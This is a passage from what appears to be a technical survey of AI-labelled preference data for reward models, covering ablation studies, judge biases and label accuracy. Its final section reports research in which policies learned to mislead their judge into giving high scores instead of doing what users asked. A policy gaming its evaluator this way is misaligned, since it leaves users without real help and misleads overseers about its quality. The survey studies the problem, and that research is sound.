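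Other recent work makes pairs by altering existing answers. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) improves weak tutoring replies in chosen respects and spoils good ones in a controlled way, which yields 11,346 pairs. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) alter a language model's numerical representation of each answer rather than its text. They make small random changes to a compressed version of the representation and keep the original label. Starting from 1,000 labelled pairs, they report that this produces better reward models than generating text does, and is 18 times as fast. The label is sure to stay correct only if the original answers were far enough apart in reward. If the changes can reduce the difference by up to 0.3, a pair that starts 1.0 apart keeps its order, but one that starts 0.2 apart may not.

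### When the built-in winner is not better

A method meant to produce a worse answer can produce one that is just as good. One training example in *Self-Taught Evaluators* asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers give 35% with the same calculation, but the judge prefers the one that says "percentage difference" over the one that says "percentage increase" because its wording is closer to the question. The altered question used to produce the worse answer evidently had the same solution as the original, so the example trained the judge to choose by wording.

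Occasional mistakes of this sort may do little harm. Geng and colleagues' size-based labels disagreed with GPT-4o on a fifth of the pairs, yet the policy trained on them was equally good. As with judged labels, scattered mistakes mostly narrow the gap between the scores and leave the better answer with the higher score.

The drawback is that a developer may not notice wrong labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that reversing 10% of the labels in human preference data lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The reward model also relied more on answer length as the labels got worse. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, at which point the labels carry no information about which answer is better.

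### Learning the marks of the method

Even if the winner in every pair is better, the reward model may learn to recognise it by an easier cue than quality. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model from ByteDance, gives this as a reason not to make losers by inserting errors. It cites earlier studies in which reward models learned the patterns that distinguish edited answers from originals and then generalised poorly. The Seed team instead samples several answers to questions with known solutions. It ranks correct answers in the required format highest, then wrong answers in that format, then wrong answers in the wrong format. The same sampling process produces all the answers, so none has patterns left by editing.

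Geng and colleagues tested how far a policy can follow such a mark. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. They trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, and the average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word made a heading. When they instead trained it to imitate the answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. Preference training can therefore push a model far beyond the preferred answers in whatever way they differ from the rejected ones. This effect is how weak answers could improve Tülu 3, but it can also amplify a mark left by the method used to make the pairs.

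Yang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. When their opposed prompts mentioned politeness, the policy soon learned to begin most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of those mentions.

Safety training gives stronger evidence of damage. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired winning answers from GPT-4o with losing answers from the model being trained. A simple classifier could easily tell winners from losers, and the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. Yet the trained models remained easy to manipulate into giving harmful answers. The safest models came from pairs in which both answers were the model's own, with a reward model choosing the best and the worst. The methods performed about equally well on general knowledge and reasoning tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Geng and colleagues took both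 answers from the same family of models, which probably left fewer signs of which model wrote each answer for the policy to exploit.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) partly answers this objection. Its constructed winners and losers share much of their wording, and reward models' preferences mostly stayed the same when the researchers paraphrased the answers. The winners also shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as many words with the user's criteria as the losers did, which suggests that the difference lies in the content. But the paper tested existing reward models, and a model trained on such pairs might still learn a shortcut, such as counting words from the criteria.

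Developers can also counter a known shortcut by adding pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses this remedy after finding that preference models chose a more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time. It works only for features that somebody has already identified. Lin and colleagues try to avoid creating obvious signs of which answer was altered by telling the model to preserve an answer's style, structure and length when it inserts errors.

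### When one model writes, judges and learns

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta used one model, Llama 2 70B, in all the roles. It wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them itself, and was trained with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The trained model then repeated the process. Over the two rounds, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers with a reference model's, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The average answer also more than doubled in length.

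In this loop, only the model's own judgment decides the winner. If the model slightly favours answers with headings, the first round trains it to write more headings. In the second round, even its plainest answers have more headings than before, and it again prefers the ones with the most. The training that changes its writing may also change its judgments. *Self-Taught Evaluators* limits these problems by fixing the winner before the judge sees the pair and by restarting from the original model in each round.

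Repeated training has had mixed results. When Pace and colleagues used each new reward model as the teacher for the next, accuracy on human-labelled summaries fell, while the summaries it picked from the policy's own samples got better. Their explanation is that the human-labelled summaries came from other models, and a reward model can specialise in its own policy's writing and get worse at ranking the rest. Lin and colleagues' judge improved on average, but the average hides losses on some tests. Its accuracy at detecting invented image details rose from 30% to 53% in two rounds, dropped to 43% in the third and recovered to 51% in the fourth. On one set of varied photographs, its accuracy at judging correctness fell from 58% at the start to 52% at the end.

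*CREAM* (2024) reduces the influence of unstable judgments. After each round, the program ranks the same answers with the current model and with the previous one, and measures their agreement by Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It converts the average τ into a weight

$$C = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

and trains with weight *C* on the labels as they stand and 1 − *C* on the reversed labels. If τ is 0.6, *C* is 0.8, which works much like replacing each hard label with a soft label of 0.8 to 0.2. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, this gave more consistent rewards and better results than plain self-rewarding. It can't detect a bias that both versions share, because a lasting preference for long answers produces perfectly consistent rankings.

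### Judges that prefer their own writing

The loop is riskier if a model scores its own text higher than equally good text from other sources. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found this self-preference in GPT-4 and Llama 2 when the models judged summaries (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, 2024). Training a model to recognise its own summaries made it favour them more. But Zarei and colleagues found at most a very small effect in GPT-OSS-120b after equalising the summaries' lengths. Self-preference therefore seems to vary between models, and apparent self-preference may in some cases be a preference for longer answers.

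When a model compares two of its own answers, its preference for its own text applies to both and largely cancels out. This preference matters more when the answers come from different sources, such as the model itself and another model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favour models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model, so a developer who uses the same model to make the pairs and to test the policy may overestimate the improvement. Pace and colleagues took some precautions against this. They used Google's PaLM 2 to supply the AI labels for one of their comparison methods, and evaluated the results with GPT-4 and with a separate model trained on held-out human choices.

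## What ablation studies show about which parts matter

A pipeline like RL-SaLLM-F combines several parts, so a good final result does not show which of them produced it. To find out, researchers run ablations, in which they remove or replace one part, retrain the system and compare the results. How much a part seems to matter depends on which versions they compare.

Suppose a system has two parts, X and Y. Removing X from the full system shows whether X is still useful when Y is present. Adding X to a bare system with neither part shows what X can do alone. If X and Y do the same job, adding either one improves the bare system, but removing just one from the full system changes little. If X works only when Y is present, adding X to the bare system does nothing, while removing it from the full system makes performance much worse.

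Testing all four combinations tells these cases apart. The interaction between the parts is

$$I = s_{XY} - s_X - s_Y + s_0$$

where each *s* is the score of the version with the parts in its subscript, and *s*₀ is the score with neither. A positive value means that the parts add more together than the sum of what they add separately, and a negative value means that their benefits overlap. The full test quickly becomes expensive, since five parts have 32 combinations but only five single removals. Most papers therefore report removals.

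### The swap check and imagined movements together

Tu and colleagues tested RL-SaLLM-F with parts removed on four tasks. For Button Press, they also report label accuracy with both the swap check and the imagined movements removed, so all four combinations of the two parts can be compared.

| Label accuracy, Button Press | No imagined movements | Imagined movements | Gain from imagined movements |
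|---|---|---|---|
| No swap check | 58.2% | 63.06% | 4.9 |
| Swap check | 64.79% | 72.30% | 7.5 |
| Gain from the check | 6.6 | 9.2 | |

Checking the labels adds 6.6 points alone and 9.2 points when imagined movements are also used. Using both parts adds 14.1 points, about 2.6 more than the sum of their separate gains (11.5). This fits the idea that better labels and better training examples reinforce each other as the policy improves.

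However, the four figures rest on different pairs. Each version labels movements from its own policy, and the two checked versions seem to count only the pairs that passed, which could explain nearly all of the check's gain. The same selection can also create an interaction. If the labeller's two answers about a pair are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the accuracy of the pairs that pass is

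$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The formula gives 66.0% for a *p* of 58.2%, a gain of 7.8 points, and 74.5% for a *p* of 63.06%, a gain of 11.4 points. So the check would add 3.6 points more in the version with imagined movements, even if the two parts did not help each other during training. The formula also implies that the check would discard 47% of pairs in the second case, but RL-SaLLM-F discarded 36.7%, so the answers are not really independent. Still, selection alone could plausibly produce an interaction of 2.6 points.

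With five runs of 2,000 pairs for each version, the sampling error on the interaction would be about one point if every judgement were independent. Judgements from the same run share a policy, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the paper doesn't report how much these figures vary between runs.

For the other three tasks, there is no result for the version with neither the imagined movements nor the check. The interaction would be positive only if that version had scored above 55.5% on Door Open, 60.9% on Door Unlock and 59.3% on Handle Pull. This is plausible for Door Open. On Handle Pull, the version with imagined movements but no check reached only 61.1%, which leaves little room for a positive interaction.

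One other comparison avoids the selection problem because neither version discarded any pairs. Tu and colleagues tested the full method without the check, and a version that trained its reward model only on imagined pairs. In the second version, they still had GPT-4o-mini label recorded pairs so that they could measure its accuracy.

| Task | Recorded and imagined pairs, no check | Imagined pairs only, no check | Difference (points) |
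|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 63.06% | 62.77% | 0.3 |
| Door Open | 60.07% | 59.62% | 0.5 |
| Door Unlock | 66.29% | 59.64% | 6.7 |
| Handle Pull | 61.13% | 57.65% | 3.5 |

Training on the labelled recorded pairs seems to have led to easier pairs on Door Unlock and Handle Pull, but it made almost no difference on the other two tasks. An ablation on Button Press alone would have given the wrong impression of how useful those labels are.

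### Task success, reward curves and cost

Accurate labels are useful only if they help the policy succeed. An attempt succeeds if the arm completes the task in time and keeps it completed until the episode ends. Removing any part of RL-SaLLM-F lowered success, and removing the imagined movements lowered it most. With imagined movements alone, the policy often improved quickly at first but became unstable later. Tu and colleagues found that adding the check made training more stable.

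Judged by label accuracy, the check would wrongly appear to matter more than the imagined movements. Averaged over four tasks, removing the check lowered label accuracy by 6.6 points, and removing the imagined movements lowered it by 4.8. The check raises the measured accuracy by discarding doubtful pairs, whereas the imagined movements add examples of success, which label accuracy does not count.

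The success results are learning curves averaged over five runs. On Button Press, the full method succeeded 83.1% of the time, with a reported spread of 19.8 points across runs, so small differences between versions could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also examined the rewards the finished reward models gave to two recorded Button Press attempts. In the expert attempt, the arm goes straight to the button, presses it and stays still. In the other, the arm wanders, presses the button and then slides off, so the button springs back. The second attempt is the harder test because the reward should fall after the slip.

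The full method's learned reward followed the task reward more closely than those of the two incomplete versions. Without imagined movements, the learned reward stayed high from step 130 to step 145. With imagined pairs only, it peaked unexpectedly at step 146. Tu and colleagues suspect that errors in GPT-4o-mini's labels and distorted imagined movements caused these faults. Two attempts at one task are little evidence, but average accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of error, and a policy may learn to exploit a few wrongly rewarded moments.

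On this task, PEBBLE, which learned from the scripted teacher, had the reward curve closest to the task reward, but RL-SaLLM-F succeeded more often. Tu and colleagues suggest that the task reward may be a poor guide to the goal, or that imagined movements made training more stable.

The cost of each version is easier to compare.

| Version | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
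| Full method | 6.07 million | 2.14 million | $2.19 |
| No swap check | 5.31 million | 1.59 million | $1.75 |
| No imagined movements | 4.08 million | 1.69 million | $1.63 |
| Imagined pairs only | 3.27 million | 0.74 million | $0.93 |

At these prices, hardly anyone would drop either part to save money. Dropping one part would save around $10 with GPT-4o, which costs about 20 times as much.

### Comparisons that are missing

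The version without the check also has more training data than the full method. It stores all 2,000 recorded pairs instead of about 1,270, and it can add an imagined movement for each of them. A fairer test would discard as many pairs at random as the check removes, so that both reward models learn from equal amounts of data.

Another useful ablation would be to ask the model twice in the same order and discard the pairs on which its answers differ. Tu and colleagues describe the swapped-order check as a way to reduce randomness in the labels. If that is all it does, asking twice in the same order should work just as well, but it should do much worse if position bias is the main problem.

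The ablations also lack a version that spends the cost of a full run on labelling more pairs. The version with the check alone cost $1.63 for 2,000 pairs at two queries each, so one query each should cost about $0.82. At that rate, the price of a full run would cover about 5,400 pairs. By the earlier estimate, 5,400 labels with 58.2% accuracy are worth about 145 perfect ones, while the full method's recorded pairs are worth about 252, before counting the imagined movements. This favours the full method, but it assumes that accuracy would have stayed at 58.2%. A policy trained on more labels might have produced pairs that were easier to label.

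### Choosing pairs and exploring in SPEAR

Wu and colleagues tested the two halves of SPEAR's score for choosing pairs, answerability and the reward model's uncertainty, on the drawer-opening task.

| How the program chose pairs | Success halfway through training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| By uncertainty | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| By answerability | 21.9% | 69.7% |
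| By both | 58.4% | 80.7% |

Choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty is a standard method when a person or a scripted teacher answers every question. It hardly helped here, because the reward model is often most uncertain about pairs that the labeller can't answer either, and it learns nothing when the labeller abstains. Choosing by answerability alone gave most of the final gain. Adding uncertainty mainly made learning faster, and the combination led answerability alone by 36 points at the halfway mark and 11 at the end. Final success varied by 13 to 24 points between runs in the two best versions, so if each average covers five runs, as in the main experiments, the final lead could be chance, though the halfway lead is less likely to be.

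These tests used a program to simulate the labeller, because running a real vision-language model for every version would have been too expensive. The program compared the true task rewards of the two options, and was more likely to abstain or answer wrongly when the difference was smaller. Wu and colleagues fitted these probabilities to the average behaviour of five real models.

In this simplified simulation, the pairs most likely to get an answer are also the most likely to get a correct one. Choosing pairs by answerability therefore gives the reward model both more labels and better ones, and the experiment cannot separate the two benefits. The simulated labeller also makes its mistakes at random, with no position bias or false beliefs about the task, so the test shows how SPEAR copes with a hesitant labeller but not with one that is confidently wrong.

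SPEAR's two methods for exploring, the warm-up reward and the short periods under a random policy (relay exploration), provide another complete two-by-two table.

| Parts present | Success halfway through training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.7% | 24.8% |
| Relay exploration | 26.1% | 73.6% |
| Warm-up reward | 39.8% | 67.0% |
| Both | 92.7% | 88.3% |
| Interaction | +28.5 points | −27.5 points |

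The same two parts strongly reinforce each other halfway through training, but their gains strongly overlap by the end. By then, either part alone has raised the success rate to around 70%, so the other can't add its full gain, as the starting rate plus both separate gains would come to 116%. Reporting only the final results could therefore suggest that either part was nearly sufficient, while stopping halfway could suggest that each depended on the other.

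Wu and colleagues also tested the network that predicts abstentions. Adding local detail to overall image features lowered its mean squared error from 0.154 to 0.151. They say that better predictions lead to better queries, but they do not report training a robot with the weaker predictor. An improvement this small may have no visible effect on the drawer task.

### Rewording the question in RLAIF

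Changing the prompt takes much less compute than training a new policy, so Lee and colleagues could test more combinations. They measured how often PaLM 2's labels matched human choices on three tasks, using 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
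| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning and two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Having the labeller write out its reasoning usually helped a little. It added 1.2 to 1.4 points with the short prompt, but at most 0.6 with the detailed one. On all three tasks, combining reasoning with detailed instructions gained about 1 point less than the sum of their separate gains. A likely explanation is that a labeller that reasons about two summaries already considers coherence and accuracy, so a list of such criteria adds less.

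Worked examples made the labels for summaries and helpfulness slightly worse, but adding eight examples to the detailed prompt lowered accuracy on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. To check whether they had picked bad examples, Lee and colleagues tried ten different ones, one at a time, with the short prompt. The best only matched the result with no example. They suggest that the model could already interpret these tasks well enough that examples were a distraction. For harmlessness, two examples raised accuracy by 2.7 points with the short prompt but lowered it with a detailed prompt that also requested reasoning.

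These results don't give a rule that works on every task. The differences between prompts are mostly one or two points, far less than the 15 points between the largest and smallest labellers. Averaging several sampled chains of reasoning also did not help in the same study. A developer with a few thousand human labels can test the prompts directly, which is safer than copying the best one from another task.

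### Whether label accuracy predicts the trained policy

Tuning the labelling prompt is of little use unless a gain of one or two points in label accuracy affects the policy. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the prompt used for labelling. The short prompt gave labels with 76.1% accuracy, and the detailed prompt with reasoning gave 78.0%. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length.

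A 59% preference is surprisingly large for a 1.9-point difference in label accuracy. However, the reward model trained on the less accurate labels matched held-out human choices more often, at 77.9%, compared with 74.2% for the one behind the better policy. The table also includes the policy trained with labels from the extra-small PaLM 2.

| Source of the labels | Label accuracy | Reward model accuracy | Win rate over the baseline | Win rate corrected for length |
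|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Large model, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |
| The same recipe in the main experiment | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| Extra-small model, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The same recipe won 67% of comparisons with the baseline in one experiment and 71% in the other. This 4-point difference is as large as the one between the two prompts. After the length correction, the policy trained with the extra-small labeller did as well as the one trained with the large labeller did in the main experiment, although the extra-small labeller's labels were 15 points less accurate. Lee and colleagues say that comparing two policies is not enough for a firm conclusion. Their results don't settle whether gains in label accuracy, small or large, matter.

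The extra-small labeller's reward model was more accurate than its labels (66.4% against 62.7%). The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of pairs, but it again suggests that many of the labeller's mistakes were scattered.

A policy trained with both human and model-written labels beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained with human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and raters liked the two policies equally. The model-written labels seem to have added nothing here beyond what the human labels supplied.

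Robot experiments show that results can depend heavily on the task. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 10,000 pairs labelled by Google's Gemini. Their method, PLARE, trains the policy directly on the preferences, without a reward model. For comparison, they trained some policies with true labels and others by imitating the recorded movements.

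| Task | Accuracy of Gemini's labels | Success, imitation only | Success, Gemini's labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70.0% | 61.5% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweep Into | 69.4% | 49.3% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Door Open | 70.0% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 85.0% |
| Plate Slide | 80.7% | 39.1% | 58.7% | 57.0% |

On three tasks, Gemini's labels were right about 70% of the time. On Drawer Open, training on these labels gave 92% of the improvement over imitation that true labels gave, but on Sweep Into and Door Open it gave only about half. The paper does not report which pairs Gemini mislabelled. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but mistakes on pairs of equally bad movements would do little harm, while mistakes about the decisive moment could ruin the policy.

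RL-SaLLM-F shows a similar mismatch between label accuracy and task success. Its labels were 65% accurate on Door Open and 68% accurate on Handle Pull, but it succeeded 90% of the time on Door Open and only 57% on Handle Pull. Some of this difference must come from the difficulty of the tasks.

Luu and colleagues also compared keeping the pairs that Gemini labelled as ties with dropping them. Dropping them raised success on all four tasks, by 1.4 to 5.2 points. The gain was largest on Plate Slide, where 36% of pairs were ties. However, with four runs per version, each individual gain is within the variation between runs. The result supports Tu and colleagues' decision not to store doubtful pairs as ties, a decision they gave no figures for. The cases differ slightly, because Gemini labelled these pairs as ties itself, while RL-SaLLM-F's doubtful pairs failed a swap check.

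### The same labels in a different order

The policy can also change when the labels stay the same. In *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues trained reward models on pairs ordered from easiest to hardest. They kept the number of pairs equal and had GPT-4o compare each trained policy's answers with the original model's. The table gives the win rates for Gemma-1-2B, a small Google model.

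| Training data for the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, no special order | 83% | 86% | 80% |
| Ordinary pairs, easiest first | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| Opposed prompts only | 83% | 87% | 77% |
| Mixture of pair types, easiest first | 92% | 93% | 88% |

In the second row, the reward model's own scores determined which pairs were easy. Sorting the ordinary pairs this way added 2 to 7 points without making any label more accurate.

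The mixture added another 2 to 5 points. It began with pairs from opposed prompts, like those in RLCD, then moved to pairs of one ordinary answer and one the model had written to be good or bad, and ended with pairs of ordinary answers labelled by Llama-3.3-70B. The easy pairs alone did no better than ordinary ones overall, so cleaner labels alone don't explain the advantage. Lin and colleagues argue that a reward model also needs hard pairs, because the policy will produce answers that are difficult to rank, but that it learns more from them after the easy ones. The mixture changes both the type of pair and the source of the labels, so this test doesn't show how much each contributed.

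### Setting label accuracy directly

Two labellers can differ in the kinds of mistakes they make as well as in their accuracy, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. Müller and Kudenko (2026) isolated it in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* by starting with correct labels and flipping a chosen share of them at random. They trained 20 policies at each level of accuracy on a door-opening task from MetaWorld.

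More accurate labels led to faster learning. Policies trained on labels that were at least 60% accurate learned faster than policies trained without labels. When accuracy was below 50%, so that most labels favoured the worse state, policies learned more slowly at first than those trained without labels, but they still improved later, even when every label was wrong.

That last result is possible because the labels do not define the goal in this method. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the door is open, and the reward model only adds hints along the way. If Φ is the reward model's estimate of how good a state is, the hint for moving from state *s* to *s′* is

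$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ close to 1, moving from a state worth 0.2 to one worth 0.7 earns about 0.5, and moving back loses it again. Over an episode of *T* steps, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The method sets Φ to zero in the final state, which leaves only −Φ(*s*₀). This term depends only on where the robot started, so the hints cannot change which policy is best. Wrong labels can still send the robot in the wrong direction for a while.

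Müller and Kudenko tested this protection with real labellers, small vision-language models whose labels were between 48% and 75% accurate. On MetaWorld tasks, one of the models chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Its labels on Button Press were only 59.4% accurate, but using them as hints led to faster learning than a reward designed by hand. When Müller and Kudenko added the learned reward directly to the task reward, without the cancelling formula, it interfered with learning on Button Press and on two kitchen tasks, one of which had labels that were 70.2% accurate.

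So 59% can be good enough in one pipeline and 70% too low in another. RLAIF and RL-SaLLM-F lack this protection because the learned reward is the only description of the task that their policies receive, so the 60% threshold does not apply to them. Random flips are also less harmful than a real labeller's systematic errors, such as consistently favouring long answers.

The researchers also varied the number of labels in each batch. Five labels gave the worst results, while 10, 20 and 40 gave similar ones. This is some evidence that labelling more pairs stops helping fairly soon, although this might not hold for RL-SaLLM-F.

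### Policies that exploit their judge

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to produce whatever answers score well, and these may include kinds that never appeared in the pairs developers used to test their labeller. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge's accuracy on fixed data predicts the results of such training.

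The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the reference and trained smaller Qwen3 models to copy its scores, which run from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Each judge's scores then served as the reward for training policies, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts. In the table, an agreement of 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

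| Judge | Agreement with the reference on fixed data | Reference's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall sharply |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference | 89.7 | Rise, then fall sharply |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Rise, then fall sharply |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the reference | 85.9 | Keep rising to a high level |
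| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the reference | 89.3 | Keep rising to a high level |

The judge with the highest agreement produced policies whose scores collapsed. Two judges with almost identical agreement (86.0 and 85.9) produced opposite results. In every case the policies earned nearly the maximum reward from their own judge, so the collapse was not visible in the training reward.

Two common remedies, larger judges without reasoning and a penalty for drifting from the original model like the one in RLAIF, did not prevent the collapse, though the larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak first. Longer reasoning worked better. Policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge did worse when it had learned from short reasoning traces, averaging 43 tokens, than when it used about 200, and they did best when it used nearly 1,000. Longer reasoning also raised the judge's agreement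 on fixed data from 79.9 to 89.3, so in this comparison agreement and policy performance did improve together.

Training judges to copy the reference's reasoning led to policies that the reference scored highly, but at least one of these policies got its high scores by exploiting a weakness in the reference. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all of them misled the judge into giving high marks instead of doing what the user asked. The reasoning judges had the same weakness as the reference, so training with them taught the policy to exploit it.

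GPT-4.1 had the same weakness as GPT-OSS-120B. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, this policy won about 90% of the time. It was based on Llama 3.1 8B but ranked above several much larger models. Judges that compared two answers instead of scoring one also had this weakness, and training with them took about six times as long.

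This is the hardest failure to predict from measurements of label accuracy. A judge may agree with its reference on nearly every ordinary answer and still be wrong about a rare kind, which the policy then learns to produce every time. A second model used as the reference may also fail to detect the error. In this case, Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference model's instructions several times to target the trick, and it still gave the answers high scores.
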